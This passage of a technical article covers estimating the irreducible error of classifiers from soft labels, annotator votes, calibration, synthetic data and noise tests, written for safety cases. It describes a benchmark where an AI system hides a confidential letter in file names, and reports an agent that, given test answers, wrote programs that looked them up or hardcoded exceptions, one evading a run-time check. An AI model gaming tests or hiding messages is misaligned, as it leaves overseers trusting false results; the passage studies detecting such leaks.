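where c is the soft label of each input. If five inputs have hazard probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, the smaller probabilities are 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.05, and their average is 17.4%.

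The formula needs only the two probabilities for an image to give how often the best classifier fails on it, so the calculation is no harder for photographs than for a sensor with three readings. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient data. But nobody can later tell from the stored numbers whether the labellers had the same information as the classifier.

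### The effect of too few votes

People rarely know exact probabilities, so developers usually collect several hard labels for each input and use the share of votes for a class as its soft label. With few votes per input, the estimated limit is too low.

Suppose an input has a hazard probability of 0.2 and receives three independent votes. All three agree 52% of the time, and the input then contributes zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. The expected contribution is 0.48 × 1/3 = 0.16 instead of 0.2. The missing 0.04 comes from samples in which "hazard" wins the vote by chance, because the formula then counts the "no hazard" votes instead.

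The known probabilities for the three warehouse readings show how the shortfall would affect an average.

| Votes per input | Posterior 0.01 | Posterior 0.20 | Posterior 0.50 | Warehouse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.186 | 0.313 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.199 | 0.377 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 3.4% |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 3.5% |

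Collecting more votes per input reduces the shortfall, but labelling more inputs does not. Ushio and colleagues prove that the expected estimate is never above the Bayes error, provided that the votes are independent and follow the true posterior. They also show that the rate at which the shortfall shrinks depends on the posterior. For inputs with a posterior well away from 0.5, doubling the number of votes at least halves the upper bound on the shortfall, but at exactly 0.5, halving the bound takes four times as many votes. If every posterior is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, 50 votes per input guarantee a shortfall of no more than about half a percentage point.

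Without such knowledge of the posteriors, the guarantee is much weaker. Ushio and colleagues derive a general limit on the shortfall that requires only an upper bound on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best existing model. They apply it to a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 50 votes per image. They calculate that the earlier guarantee from Ishida and colleagues allowed a shortfall of 0.557, which is useless because a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. The formula printed in the earlier paper gives about 0.415, which is only slightly more useful. The new limit is 0.00276, about 200 times smaller than 0.557.

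However, the best model's error rate on this task is 0.0005, so the guaranteed limit is more than five times the largest possible Bayes error. A simpler argument gives a limit of 0.0005, because the expected estimate lies between zero and the Bayes error, so the shortfall cannot exceed the Bayes error. For a model with a 5% error rate, the new limit with 50 votes is about 4.0 percentage points, only slightly better than the 5.0 points from the simpler argument. The actual shortfall can be far smaller, as in the warehouse example, where it is 0.1 points.

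Ishida and colleagues remove the bias when the developer also knows which class is more probable for each input. The developer then counts the votes against that class, even when they are the majority. This knowledge is hard to obtain, but a developer without it can hold back one vote and check whether the majority of the others predicts it. With a posterior of 0.2, the majority of three votes differs from a fourth vote 26% of the time. This rate is an upper bound on the Bayes error, because the majority vote cannot predict a new label better than the best classifier. Four votes per input therefore give an expected range of 0.16 to 0.26 around the true 0.2.

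### Counting disagreements

The rate at which two independent labels disagree, d = E[2η(1 − η)], is also the limit of the one-neighbour error, so Cover and Hart's bounds apply to it:

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ d.

Here the formula needs no unlimited sample of close neighbours, because both labels belong to the same input.

Suppose two supervisors independently judge 1,000 stacks of pallets as "safe" or "unsafe" and disagree on 120 of them, a disagreement rate of 12%. The bounds on the limit are then 6.4% and 12%. Allowing for sampling error widens them to about 5.3% and 14.2%. These bounds apply when the label is the opinion of one randomly chosen supervisor, not the majority opinion of a panel.

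With more than two votes per input, the developer can compare every pair of votes. If two of five supervisors call a stack unsafe, six of the ten pairs disagree. The share of disagreeing pairs is correct on average with two or more votes, so the bounds avoid the shortfall described above. With two or three votes, the average of the smaller vote shares is exactly half the share of disagreeing pairs, so it is a lower bound on the limit, not an estimate of it. Projects with so few votes should report the disagreement bounds. With ten or more votes, the average of the smaller shares is usually more informative.

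### What the votes measure

Both calculations give the lowest error anyone could achieve when predicting one more vote. This equals the Bayes error only if the votes follow the true label probabilities for the input the classifier receives.

The best-known example of a mismatch is the overestimate on CIFAR-10 described earlier, which arose because annotators judged shrunken images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced their votes as a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Each of the 10,000 test images has 47 to 63 votes from people who chose one of ten classes. CIFAR-10's creators had instead obtained the original labels by searching the web for each class name, shrinking the pictures they found and then asking people only to remove mislabelled ones.

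The effect on the estimate is large. In *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (2023), Jeong, Cardone and Dytso estimate from these votes that the Bayes error for separating animals from vehicles is 0.50%. That is ten times the 0.05% error rate of the best model, the Vision Transformer.

Ishida and colleagues, who first noticed the contradiction, suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images, so they tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new images chosen to resemble the originals. Its error rose but stayed below the estimate. They then scored the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes, and its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate. They concluded that the network had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H.

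The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate is, by construction, the lowest average error any classifier could have against those same votes, so a classifier could fall below it only by chance. The result shows that the network predicts the votes about as well as possible, but not that its errors against the original labels are unavoidable.

Annotators can also share a mistake. Suppose a worker in grey overalls stands against a grey wall in half of a set of nearly identical recordings, and every annotator labels all of them "clear". Nobody disagrees, so the estimated limit is zero, but a classifier that also cannot detect the worker would be wrong on half the recordings. Hiring more annotators with the same training would not reveal the problem.

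Unequal skill among annotators has the opposite effect. If one annotator is always right and another makes random mistakes on 20% of recordings, they disagree on that 20%. The lower bound is then 11% even if every recording has a clear answer, so labelling mistakes look like an unavoidable limit on the classifier.

*When annotators disagree* describes repeated labelling as a common way for companies to reduce annotators' errors, by combining the labels through a majority vote or soft labels. This treats disagreement as a fault to remove, but a team estimating the Bayes error takes it to be a property of the task. A developer cannot tell from the votes alone which interpretation is right, but can find out more by mixing in recordings with known answers, such as one of a colleague who was asked to stand behind a rack. If annotators disagree about these recordings as often as about the others,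 the developer should not treat their disagreement as a lower bound on the model's error.

Labelling instructions can hide disagreement too. If the guidelines tell annotators to choose "clear" whenever they are unsure, they all give an ambiguous recording the same label. The same happens if annotators discuss difficult cases before recording their votes. If the developer deletes every case without a clear majority, the estimate applies only to the easier cases that remain. To get usable votes, the developer should show annotators exactly what the classifier receives, collect the votes separately and keep all the cases.

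### Using a model's probabilities as soft labels

Votes are expensive, so a developer may prefer a trained model's own probabilities. But neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimate too low. Ishida and colleagues found this in three of their four simulated tasks.

Calibrating the model does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every input a probability of 0.5 led to an estimate of 50% instead of zero. Any calibrated model outputs the class to which it assigns the larger probability, and its error rate on those inputs equals the smaller probability. The average of the smaller probabilities is therefore the model's own error rate.

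A developer who uses a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities in this way will always find that the model has reached the estimated limit, however poor the model is. This estimate is a valid upper bound on the Bayes error, but it contains no more information about the limit than the model's error rate does.

Imperfect calibration can make the estimate almost any value. A two-class network gives each input a raw score s, which software converts into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). The temperature T controls how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. A raw score of 2 becomes 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.60 at 5. The chosen class is the same each time, so the error rate does not change, but the input's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.40.

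Khandale (July 2026) measured this effect in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* by varying the temperature from 0.25 to 5 on eight two-class image tasks. The table shows the tasks with the smallest and largest changes.

| Task | Test error at every temperature | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five | 3.39% | 0.36% | 20.4% | 56 |
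| Fashion-MNIST, upper-body garments against other items | 0.15% | 0.016% | 15.9% | 980 |

Khandale also proves that the same classifier can produce any estimate between zero and 50%, depending on the temperature, as long as no raw score is exactly zero.

Few developers would choose such extreme temperatures, so these ratios overstate the error in a typical project. But reasonable choices also gave different estimates. For the CIFAR-10 task of separating animals from artefacts, one calibrated network gave 1.7%, five networks combined gave 2.0% and the CIFAR-10H votes gave 1.2%. (The last figure is higher than the 0.50% from Jeong and colleagues, probably because Khandale followed Ishida and colleagues in grouping birds with the artefacts.) Khandale recommends that anyone who reports such an estimate also describe how they produced the probabilities.

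### Isotonic calibration

Ushio and colleagues give a method for correcting soft labels that have the wrong values but the right order. It requires a score and one hard label for each input, and the hard label must be drawn from the true posterior.

1. Sort the inputs from the lowest score to the highest, and write down their hard labels in that order, with 1 for a hazard and 0 for no hazard.
2. Treat each label as a probability. Wherever a higher probability comes before a lower one, replace both with their average. Continue merging neighbouring groups until the probabilities never fall.
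3. Average the smaller of each probability and its complement, as before.

Suppose the labels of ten inputs, in order of score, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first 1 comes before two 0s, so these three inputs each get a probability of 1/3. The next 1 comes before one 0, so these two inputs each get 1/2. The probabilities are then 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, and the estimate is (3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2)/10 = 20%.

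When no two scores are equal, the isotonic calibration estimate is the lowest error rate that any single cut-off on the score could achieve on the same sample. In the example, a rule that outputs "hazard" only for the two highest scores makes two mistakes in ten. If the scores rank the inputs by their true hazard probability, the best cut-off is also the best classifier, and the estimate converges to the Bayes error. The guaranteed bound on the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3) for n inputs, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

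If the order is wrong, the estimate will be too high with enough data, unless one cut-off still matches the best classifier. Scores based on the old warehouse sensor would still give 3.5% after the developer added the second sensor and lowered the true limit to 2.6%. Random noise in the scores causes a similar problem. For scores based on votes, the theorem by Ushio and colleagues adds an error term that shrinks with more votes per input but not with more inputs.

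Ishida's and Ushio's teams both applied soft-label methods to acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated the limit at between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. These estimates measure how accurately the average score predicts the committee's decision, because the soft label is based only on that score and the hard label is the decision. Someone who also read the reviews might predict the decision better. Ushio and colleagues describe such a figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one, but the committee's decision may itself be wrong, and the data don't show how often.

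On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration removed most of the overestimate caused by the reduced images, and it also did well in tests with artificial label noise. But the choice of calibration method matters. In a simulation with 10,000 inputs, Ushio and colleagues distorted the probabilities with a formula that another method, beta calibration, can reverse exactly. Beta calibration still performed poorly, and in one setting its estimates got worse with more votes per input.

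### More than two classes and separate error rates

To handle any number of classes, Jeong and colleagues replace the smaller probability with 1 minus the largest one. An image with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes contributes 0.3. The estimate is correct on average when the soft labels are exact. To limit the influence of a few badly wrong labels, they divide the data into groups, estimate the limit for each and take the median.

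They also cover data with a single hard label per input. For each input, their method averages the labels of all inputs within a chosen distance and uses the average as a soft label. It worked well on simulated data with two measurements per input, where it needed about 10,000 examples. But it again relies on similar inputs having similar label probabilities, so it shares the weaknesses of nearest-neighbour methods.

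Jeong and colleagues' estimates for all ten classes of two image datasets are far above the best models' error rates. The estimate from CIFAR-10H is 4.6%, against a best error rate of 0.5%. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the estimate from repeated votes is 28%, against 3.1%. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the test images, or that annotators without expertise added noise. Overfitting is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. The Fashion-MNIST figure probably reflects how hard people find it to tell a shirt from a coat in a 28 × 28 pixel image, which a trained network can do much more reliably.

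Jeong and colleagues' third dataset contains film ratings from the website MovieLens. To get soft labels, they rescaled ratings of 0.5 to 5 stars to run from 0 to 1 and treated the result as the probability that a user likes the film. But rescaled ratings are not probabilities, and a film that every user rates at 3.5 stars gets an estimated error of 33% although nobody disagrees about it. Their overall estimate of 31% is therefore hard to interpret. Even if the labels were real probabilities, the estimate would apply only to a system that knows nothing about the individual user.

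*Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows that soft labels can also give the rates of missed hazards and false alarms separately. The miss rate of the classifier with the fewest errors is the sum of the hazard probabilities of all inputs for which it outputs "no hazard", divided by the expected number of hazards. If the warehouse classifier raises the alarm only on high readings, it misses 2.5 of the 3.5 hazards in every 100 cases, or 71%.

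The paper's formula for unknown class frequencies needs a correction before use. It estimates the frequency of hazards as the share of inputs that are more likely than not to be hazards. In the warehouse, that share is 2% if the 50:50 high readings count as hazards, but hazards occur in 3.5% of cases. The formula would therefore give an impossible miss rate of 125%. Dividing by the average soft label (3.5%) instead gives the correct rate of 71%.

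### GoEmotions: one classifier, opposite verdicts

When each input has only a few votes, the choice of estimator can determine whether a model appears to have reached its limit. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows this on GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. Annotators chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". Inoshita merged the emotions into seven groups and found that a public classifier's answer differed from a randomly chosen annotator's 38.8% of the time.

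Inoshita estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 25.8% from raw vote shares, but this is too low because there are so few votes. The NSB estimator, which corrects for small samples by assuming in advance how varied the votes are likely to be, gave 39.1%. The classifier could improve by 13 percentage points under the first estimate but has no room to improve under the second.

Using the same votes to set the limit and to score the classifier can make the result look better than it is. Inoshita therefore divided each text's annotators into two groups, one for each purpose, and calculated what share of the classifier's error was irreducible. The estimates ranged from 38%, using raw vote shares after an adjustment for annotators' mistakes, to 103%, using methods that correct for small samples. The true share cannot exceed 100%, so Inoshita treats a higher estimate as a warning about the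 estimate or the data, not as a sign of superhuman performance.

Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the estimator least favourable to it, with emotions sorted into either seven or four groups, and after allowing for sampling error. The only claim that passed was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. The rule is sensible for a safety case because it guards against calling fixable errors unavoidable.

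Even the adjusted figure of 33% depends on the assumption that each annotator either reports a genuine reading of the text or chooses a label at random. If some annotators consistently misread sarcasm as anger, the adjustment would still count their mistakes as real ambiguity. The figure also applies only to these annotators, instructions and emotion categories, and to texts shown with the same context.

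The adjustment made a large difference on two other tasks. Before it, irony appeared more ambiguous than offensiveness. Inoshita estimated that about 26% of the irony labels and 15% of the offensiveness labels were noise. With that noise removed, the lower estimates were almost equal, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness.

Four of the five classifiers that Inoshita compared on GoEmotions were relatively small networks trained for the task. The fifth was GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. It had the highest error rate, at 52.6%. The similar error rates of the best three, between 38.2% and 38.8%, are therefore weak evidence that a current model could not do better.

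More votes per text would narrow the range of estimates. It was about 10 percentage points wide for GoEmotions with four groups of emotions, and about 5 points for BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has 8.5 annotators per text. A developer can run a small pilot study to see how quickly the range narrows before paying for votes on the whole dataset.

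## Testing an estimator before relying on it

Estimates of the irreducible share of one classifier's error on GoEmotions ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. A developer choosing among estimators needs evidence of which ones work on similar data, preferably before seeing their results for the real system. The developer can get some of this evidence by running each estimator on artificial data with a known Bayes error, rerunning it after adding a known amount of label noise to the real data, and comparing its estimate with the best model's held-out error.

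### Artificial data with a known answer

Anyone who writes the program that generates a dataset can also work out its Bayes error. The result of such a test carries over to a real project only if the artificial data have a similar size, number of measurements and structure. Wheat and colleagues built their tests around fault detection in machines, where healthy readings may form one compact cluster while faulty ones spread out along a curve. They used four kinds of two-class problem:

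- one cluster per class
- clusters of the two classes alternating along a line
- a row of clusters against a spherical shell
- nested shells, arranged like a bull's eye

Each combination of problem, sample size and number of measurements had about 2,500 simulations, spread evenly over true Bayes errors from 1% to 49%. The goal was for 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide.

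Nearest-neighbour estimates were usually the most accurate. The table shows the width of the 95% range, in percentage points, for the best estimator on the easiest and hardest problems. The table excludes a reference method that is particularly suited to single clusters.

| Measurements per example | One cluster per class, 1,000 examples of each | One cluster per class, 2,500 of each | Nested shells, 1,000 of each | Nested shells, 2,500 of each |
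|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 12.1 |

Wheat and colleagues use the hardest problem to derive minimum sample sizes of 1,000 examples per class with two measurements, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. With six or more measurements, no estimator met the target on nested shells at any sample size they tried.

These widths are optimistic, because Wheat and colleagues chose the best estimator for each case by comparing the results with the true answer, which a developer can't do with real data. The nearest-neighbour error rate was closest to the truth with few measurements, the midpoint of its bounds with a moderate number, and the lower bound with many. Choosing the wrong estimator can produce a large error. With alternating clusters, 20 measurements and 1,000 examples per class, the 95% range for the nearest-neighbour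 error rate extended to 10.4 points above the true Bayes error, and even the "lower bound" could be 5.0 points too high.

A 5-point range is also too wide for many safety decisions, since it could not separate a Bayes error of 3.5% from a model error of 5%. But some of that width comes from including very high Bayes errors. In one set of simulations, chance alone gave even the best possible classifier a 95% range of 3.6 points when tested on 1,000 examples per class. With a Bayes error of 3.5% and the same number of examples, chance would account for only about 1.6 points. Developers should therefore repeat the simulations with Bayes errors close to the one they expect.

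Wheat and colleagues advise against expecting to correct a real estimate by subtracting the estimator's bias on artificial data. The bias changed with the true Bayes error, the sample size, the number of measurements and the kind of problem, so a correction from one setting would be wrong in another. For some estimators, more data made the results more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth.

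For a safety case, the most useful test result is how often the estimator's lower bound exceeds the true Bayes error. Suppose a team has 1,500 recordings per class, each with 12 vibration measurements, and expects a Bayes error between 1% and 5%. It could generate 1,000 datasets of that size for each of several artificial problems, including some in which certain measurements carry no information. If the lower bound is too high in more than 5% of the runs for any problem, the team should not use the method. Passing the test supports using the method only to the extent that the artificial data resemble the real data, and the team cannot fully confirm that resemblance from the real data.

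### Realistic images with a computable limit

Clusters and shells are poor substitutes for photographs, so Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, generate images with a normalising flow, a neural network that turns random numbers into an image through reversible steps. Each class starts from its own normal distribution, which differs from the others only in its average. Reversible steps preserve all information about the class, so the images have exactly the same Bayes error as the original distributions.

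This turns a hard problem about thousands of pixels into an easy one. For two equally common classes whose averages are δ standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is

1 − Φ(δ/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With δ = 4, the result is 2.3%. The developer can then change the difficulty with a setting called the temperature, which multiplies the standard deviations. Doubling it halves δ to 2 and raises the Bayes error to 15.9%, using the same trained network.

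Theisen and colleagues used this method to test classifiers. They generated artificial versions of the MNIST digits and the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures at several temperatures, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images each. In some cases, but not all, a modern network's error came very close to the known Bayes error. A developer can test a Bayes-error estimator in the same way. This involves training a flow on the project's own images, setting the temperature to give a Bayes error of, say, 3%, and generating as many images as the real dataset contains.

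With this method, Theisen and colleagues used colour images of at most 32 × 32 pixels because calculating the Bayes error for 64 × 64 images needed too much memory. A team with larger images would have to shrink them or estimate the Bayes error by drawing a large sample from the normal distributions.

The flow's Bayes error should not be taken as the limit on the real task. Theisen and colleagues describe their result as the exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution, and they found the approximation good in some cases and poor in others. Normal distributions also overlap everywhere, so every generated image could belong to any class and the Bayes error is always above zero. The flow will therefore give a positive limit even for two classes whose real photographs never overlap.

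### Text with exact probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* applies the same idea to written cases. Its three simulated settings concern whether a scientific paper is accepted, whether a company defaults on its debts, and whether an AI system has hidden a confidential letter in a file name. In each, a program draws a complete set of facts at random and applies a fixed rule to determine the outcome. It then writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts.

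The designers find the exact probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of all the complete sets of facts that would produce the same memo, then calculating what share of that total comes from sets in which the outcome occurs. Suppose three sets of facts fit a memo, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the company defaults only in the first. The probability of default given the memo is then 0.02/0.04, or 50%.

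In the file-name setting, every file name includes 16 random letters. In half of all cases, the AI system replaces the letter at a certain position with the confidential letter. When the memo reveals the confidential letter, an auditor can check whether it appears at that position. It always does if the system hid it, and it does by accident in 1 in 26 of the other cases. If the letter matches, the probability that the system hid it is therefore 26/27, or about 96%. The best classifier outputs "hidden" for every match, and its only errors are the accidental matches, which make up 1/2 × 1/26 = 1.9% of all cases.

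If the memo only narrows the confidential letter to a range of four, accidental matches are about four times as common and the Bayes error rises to 7.4%. The other settings work similarly.

| Setting | Bayes error with the most informative memo | After hiding one item | After hiding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper acceptance | 3.4% | 9.1% (novelty) | 10.9% (also technical validity) |
| Company default | 2.6% | 10.8% (cash reserves) | 16.7% (also the timing of loan repayments) |
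| Hidden letter | 1.9% | 7.4% (four-letter range) | 14.5% (eight-letter range) |

Even the most informative memos leave some error. For papers and companies, this error comes from a random adjustment to the outcome that no memo includes. Without the adjustment, the Bayes error for company default would be zero with the full memo and 9.9% with a memo that omits the cash reserves. Almost all of the 10.8% in the table therefore comes from omitting the cash reserves, and a developer who could obtain that figure would be wrong to call the error unavoidable.

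The limits also apply to language models that read the memos. Each fact always appears as the same fixed phrase or in the same numerical format, so a reader can recover all the visible facts, and the wording contains no further clues. But the memos read like filled-in forms, so an estimator that works on them may do worse on ordinary prose.

In the benchmark's test of nearest-neighbour bounds with 4,000 cases, half of them used for reference, the interval between the lower and upper bounds often lay entirely above the true Bayes error. The problem was worst with the most informative memos, and extra data reduced it only slowly.

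This is probably because the neighbours were too different. The relevant facts can occur in 19,683 combinations for a paper and 78,732 for a company, so 2,000 reference cases cover at most about a tenth of the paper combinations and a fortieth of the company ones. The closest reference case therefore usually differs in some fact that affects the outcome. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a report, which make similar cases seem further apart. Removing them lowered the estimates for the most informative memos, but the estimates still did not match the true values.

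The file-name setting is even less suitable for a distance-based method. The random letters almost never repeat, and a standard way of comparing them does not help predict the label, so *ProbabilityBench* omits the nearest-neighbour estimators. A neighbour's label would be no better than a coin toss, which would put the lower bound on error near 50% instead of 1.9%. A search for a better model can find structure that a distance measure misses. In this setting, an AI agent given 50 labelled memos worked out the rule and wrote a short program that matched the best possible classifier on all 500 test cases.

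### Adding known noise to real data

Artificial data may differ from real data in ways that matter. FeeBee, the evaluation method of Renggli and colleagues, therefore starts from the real dataset and makes its labels worse by a known amount. For each example, with probability ρ, it replaces the label with one chosen uniformly at random from the C classes. If the original Bayes error is R, the new one is

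R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

Uniform noise does not change which class is most probable for an input, so the best classifier stays the same. It still errs at rate R on the labels that FeeBee leaves alone and at rate 1 − 1/C on the random ones, which gives the formula. With two classes, an original Bayes error of 3% and ρ = 0.2, the new Bayes error is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%.

The original R is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the true error rate of the best available model. Putting these two bounds into the formula gives an allowed range at each noise level. FeeBee repeats the estimate at 11 noise levels, from no replaced labels to all of them, and scores how far the estimates fall outside the range. The noise must affect the reference and test examples alike, or they would come from different populations.

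Renggli and colleagues compared seven kinds of estimator on three image datasets and three sets of reviews. The table shows how four of them scored as lower bounds, where 0 is ideal and random guessing scores 1.

| Dataset | Best model's error | One neighbour | Several neighbours | Spanning tree | Kernel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
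| CIFAR-100 | 3.92% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.79% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| SST2 film reviews | 3.2% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Yelp reviews | 27.8% | 0.03 | 0.00 | No result | 0.20 |

A vote among several neighbours scored best or tied for best on every dataset except IMDB, where its leave-one-out version came first with 0.15. No method was consistently best for upper bounds.

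These scores use the embedding and settings that worked best for each method, which a developer could find only by running the noise test. Renggli and colleagues also tried a simpler method, choosing whichever gave the smallest lower bound on the unaltered data. The one-neighbour and spanning-tree scores got worse by at most 0.01, while the score for several neighbours got worse by up to 0.14 and the one for kernel densities by up to 0.69. A team that cannot run the full noise test is therefore safer with one neighbour or the spanning tree.

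Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare ten ways of calibrating soft labels on six datasets. Isotonic calibration was among the best three on five datasets. Platt scaling, which converts scores into probabilities with an S-shaped curve, was among the best three on all six, although it has no theoretical guarantee comparable to isotonic calibration's. Beta calibration varied much more, and its FeeBee score on Fashion-MNIST was about 37 times as high as isotonic calibration's. For methods that sort the scores into groups, the results depended on the number of groups. On Fashion-MNIST, 10 groups worked well, but 25 gave a Bayes error estimate far above the test error of a trained network.

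### What the noise test can miss

The noise test detects some errors that a single comparison with the best model would miss. In their work on the balanced error rate, Ushio and colleagues point out that an "estimator" that always returns the same number would pass the single comparison if that number is below the best model's error rate. It would fail the noise test as soon as the noise rose. They also explain that the test can expose a constant offset because the allowed range shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, and the offset eventually falls outside it.

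Some estimators' errors vary in size. Suppose the true Bayes error is 3% and the best model's error rate is 5%. One estimator always adds 1.5 points, so it gives 4.5%. Another also gives 4.5%, which is the exact Bayes error of an embedding that has lost some information.

| Share of labels replaced | True Bayes error | Allowed range | Estimate with a constant offset | Estimate from the embedding |
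|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0–5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.4% | 10.0–14.0% | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 26.5% | 25.0–27.5% | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| 0.8 | 40.6% | 40.0–41.0% | 42.1% | 40.9% |

The constant offset falls outside the allowed range once more than a quarter of the labels are random. Adding noise never pushes the embedding's estimate out of the range, because the estimate's error shrinks at the same rate as the range. The test can therefore reject this estimate only if 4.5% is above the best model's error rate before any noise is added. This means a perfect FeeBee score is no evidence that an embedding has kept all the relevant information.

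The test is much less sensitive when the best model is weak. If the best model in the example had an error rate of 28% instead of 5%, the constant offset would stay within the range until more than 94% of the labels were random. Only the last of the 11 noise levels is that high, and the estimate there would have to exceed 50% to reveal the offset. Many two-class estimators cannot produce an estimate above 50%, so the test would not detect the offset in them.

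The same weakness appears in practice on the Yelp reviews. The vote among several neighbours has a perfect lower-bound score of 0.00, but Renggli and colleagues report that it clearly tracked changes in the Bayes error poorly. They attribute the perfect score to the best model's high error rate of 27.8%. On the other datasets, changing the assumed best error by up to a quarter made almost no difference to their conclusions.

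The kind of noise used in a test can also change which estimator scores better. Ushio and colleagues compared two formulas for the lowest possible balanced error rate, both of which are correct on average when the true probabilities are known. When the replacement labels were fair coin tosses, the second formula scored better on four of six datasets. When they averaged the scores over many proportions of positive replacement labels, the first scored better on all six. A developer should therefore choose the noise before seeing the scores.

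Real ambiguity is also rarely uniform. A warehouse camera may give clear images by day and poor ones at night, whereas FeeBee adds the same noise to both. Renggli and colleagues suggest that noise could depend on such conditions, but each version would need its own formula and would suit fewer datasets.

### When a model beats the estimated limit

The easiest test is to compare the estimated irreducible error with the best model's held-out error, and a developer should repeat it whenever a better model appears. If a model's measured error is below the estimate, the cause could be chance, leaked test answers or a wrong estimate. A developer can investigate these in that order.

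1. Calculate how likely the result is by chance. Suppose the lower end of the estimated range for the Bayes error is 4.0% and a model's measured error is 3.2%. On 1,000 test cases, the best possible classifier would do at least this well about 11% of the time. On 10,000 cases, the probability is below one in 10,000.
2. Look for a leak by testing the model on new cases from the same population, collected after training ended. If the error rises above 4.0% by more than chance would explain, the old test answers probably influenced the model.
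3. If the error stays below the limit, reject the estimate. The method may have failed, or the estimate may apply to different inputs or labels, as with the shrunken CIFAR-10 images.

The safety case should rely on neither number until this is settled, because a leak would make the model look better than it is, and a wrong estimate would make fixable errors look unavoidable.

*ProbabilityBench* shows the effect of a leak under controlled conditions. An AI agent based on the language model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote programs to classify the memos. In one version of the task, it received only 50 labelled training memos. In the other, it also received the 500 test memos with their answers, and an instruction to maximise accuracy on that test set.

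When the programs had access to the answers, they often reached 100% accuracy, which is above the theoretical limit. One program for company default looked up each memo in the answer file. Its expected accuracy, calculated from the exact probabilities, was 96.1%, compared with 97.5% for the best possible classifier on the same memos. Its measured accuracy fell to 83.8% when the researchers removed the answer file, and to zero when they reversed every answer in it.

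Another program was harder to catch. It used the correct rule for finding hidden letters but also listed the file names of 11 memos in which the letter matched by accident. These exceptions raised its measured accuracy to 100% but lowered its expected accuracy from 98.2% to 96.2%. "Hidden" is still the better answer for each of those memos, because about 96% of cases with such a match are genuine. Removing the answer file changed none of the program's outputs, since it already contained the answers. A check that only blocks access to the test file at run time would have missed this leak.

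Outside a simulation, the exact probabilities are unknown, so evaluators can't calculate expected accuracy. In practice, they can use new test cases instead. These would expose both programs, because neither the answer file nor the list of exceptions would cover them.

If a model's error stays above the estimated limit, that is only weak evidence for the estimate. Even the best model's error may be far above the true limit, and this can happen on a task with little real uncertainty. Among the programs and simple classifiers in *ProbabilityBench* without access to the test answers, the gaps from the true limit for papers and companies were largest with the most informative memos, where the Bayes error was lowest.

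A leak can also go unnoticed. Suppose the warehouse limit is 3.5% and a model's true error rate is 10%, but leaked answers correct half of its mistakes on the test set. Its measured error is then 5%, which is still above the limit, so the comparison doesn't expose the leak. The leak can also spoil the noise test, because FeeBee uses the best model's measured error as an upper bound on the Bayes error. If leaked answers reduced that measured error to 1% when the true Bayes error was 3%, the allowed range at ρ = 0.2 would be 10.0% to 10.8%, and FeeBee would penalise an estimator for returning the correct answer of 12.4%. The developer should therefore confirm the best model's error on new cases before using it to test any estimator.

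## Sorting observed failures

If a model's error rate is 5% and the estimated Bayes error is 3.5%, the developer knows that about 1.5 percentage points are excess error, but not whether to correct the test labels, replace the camera or retrain the model. Somebody has to examine the individual failures to decide that.

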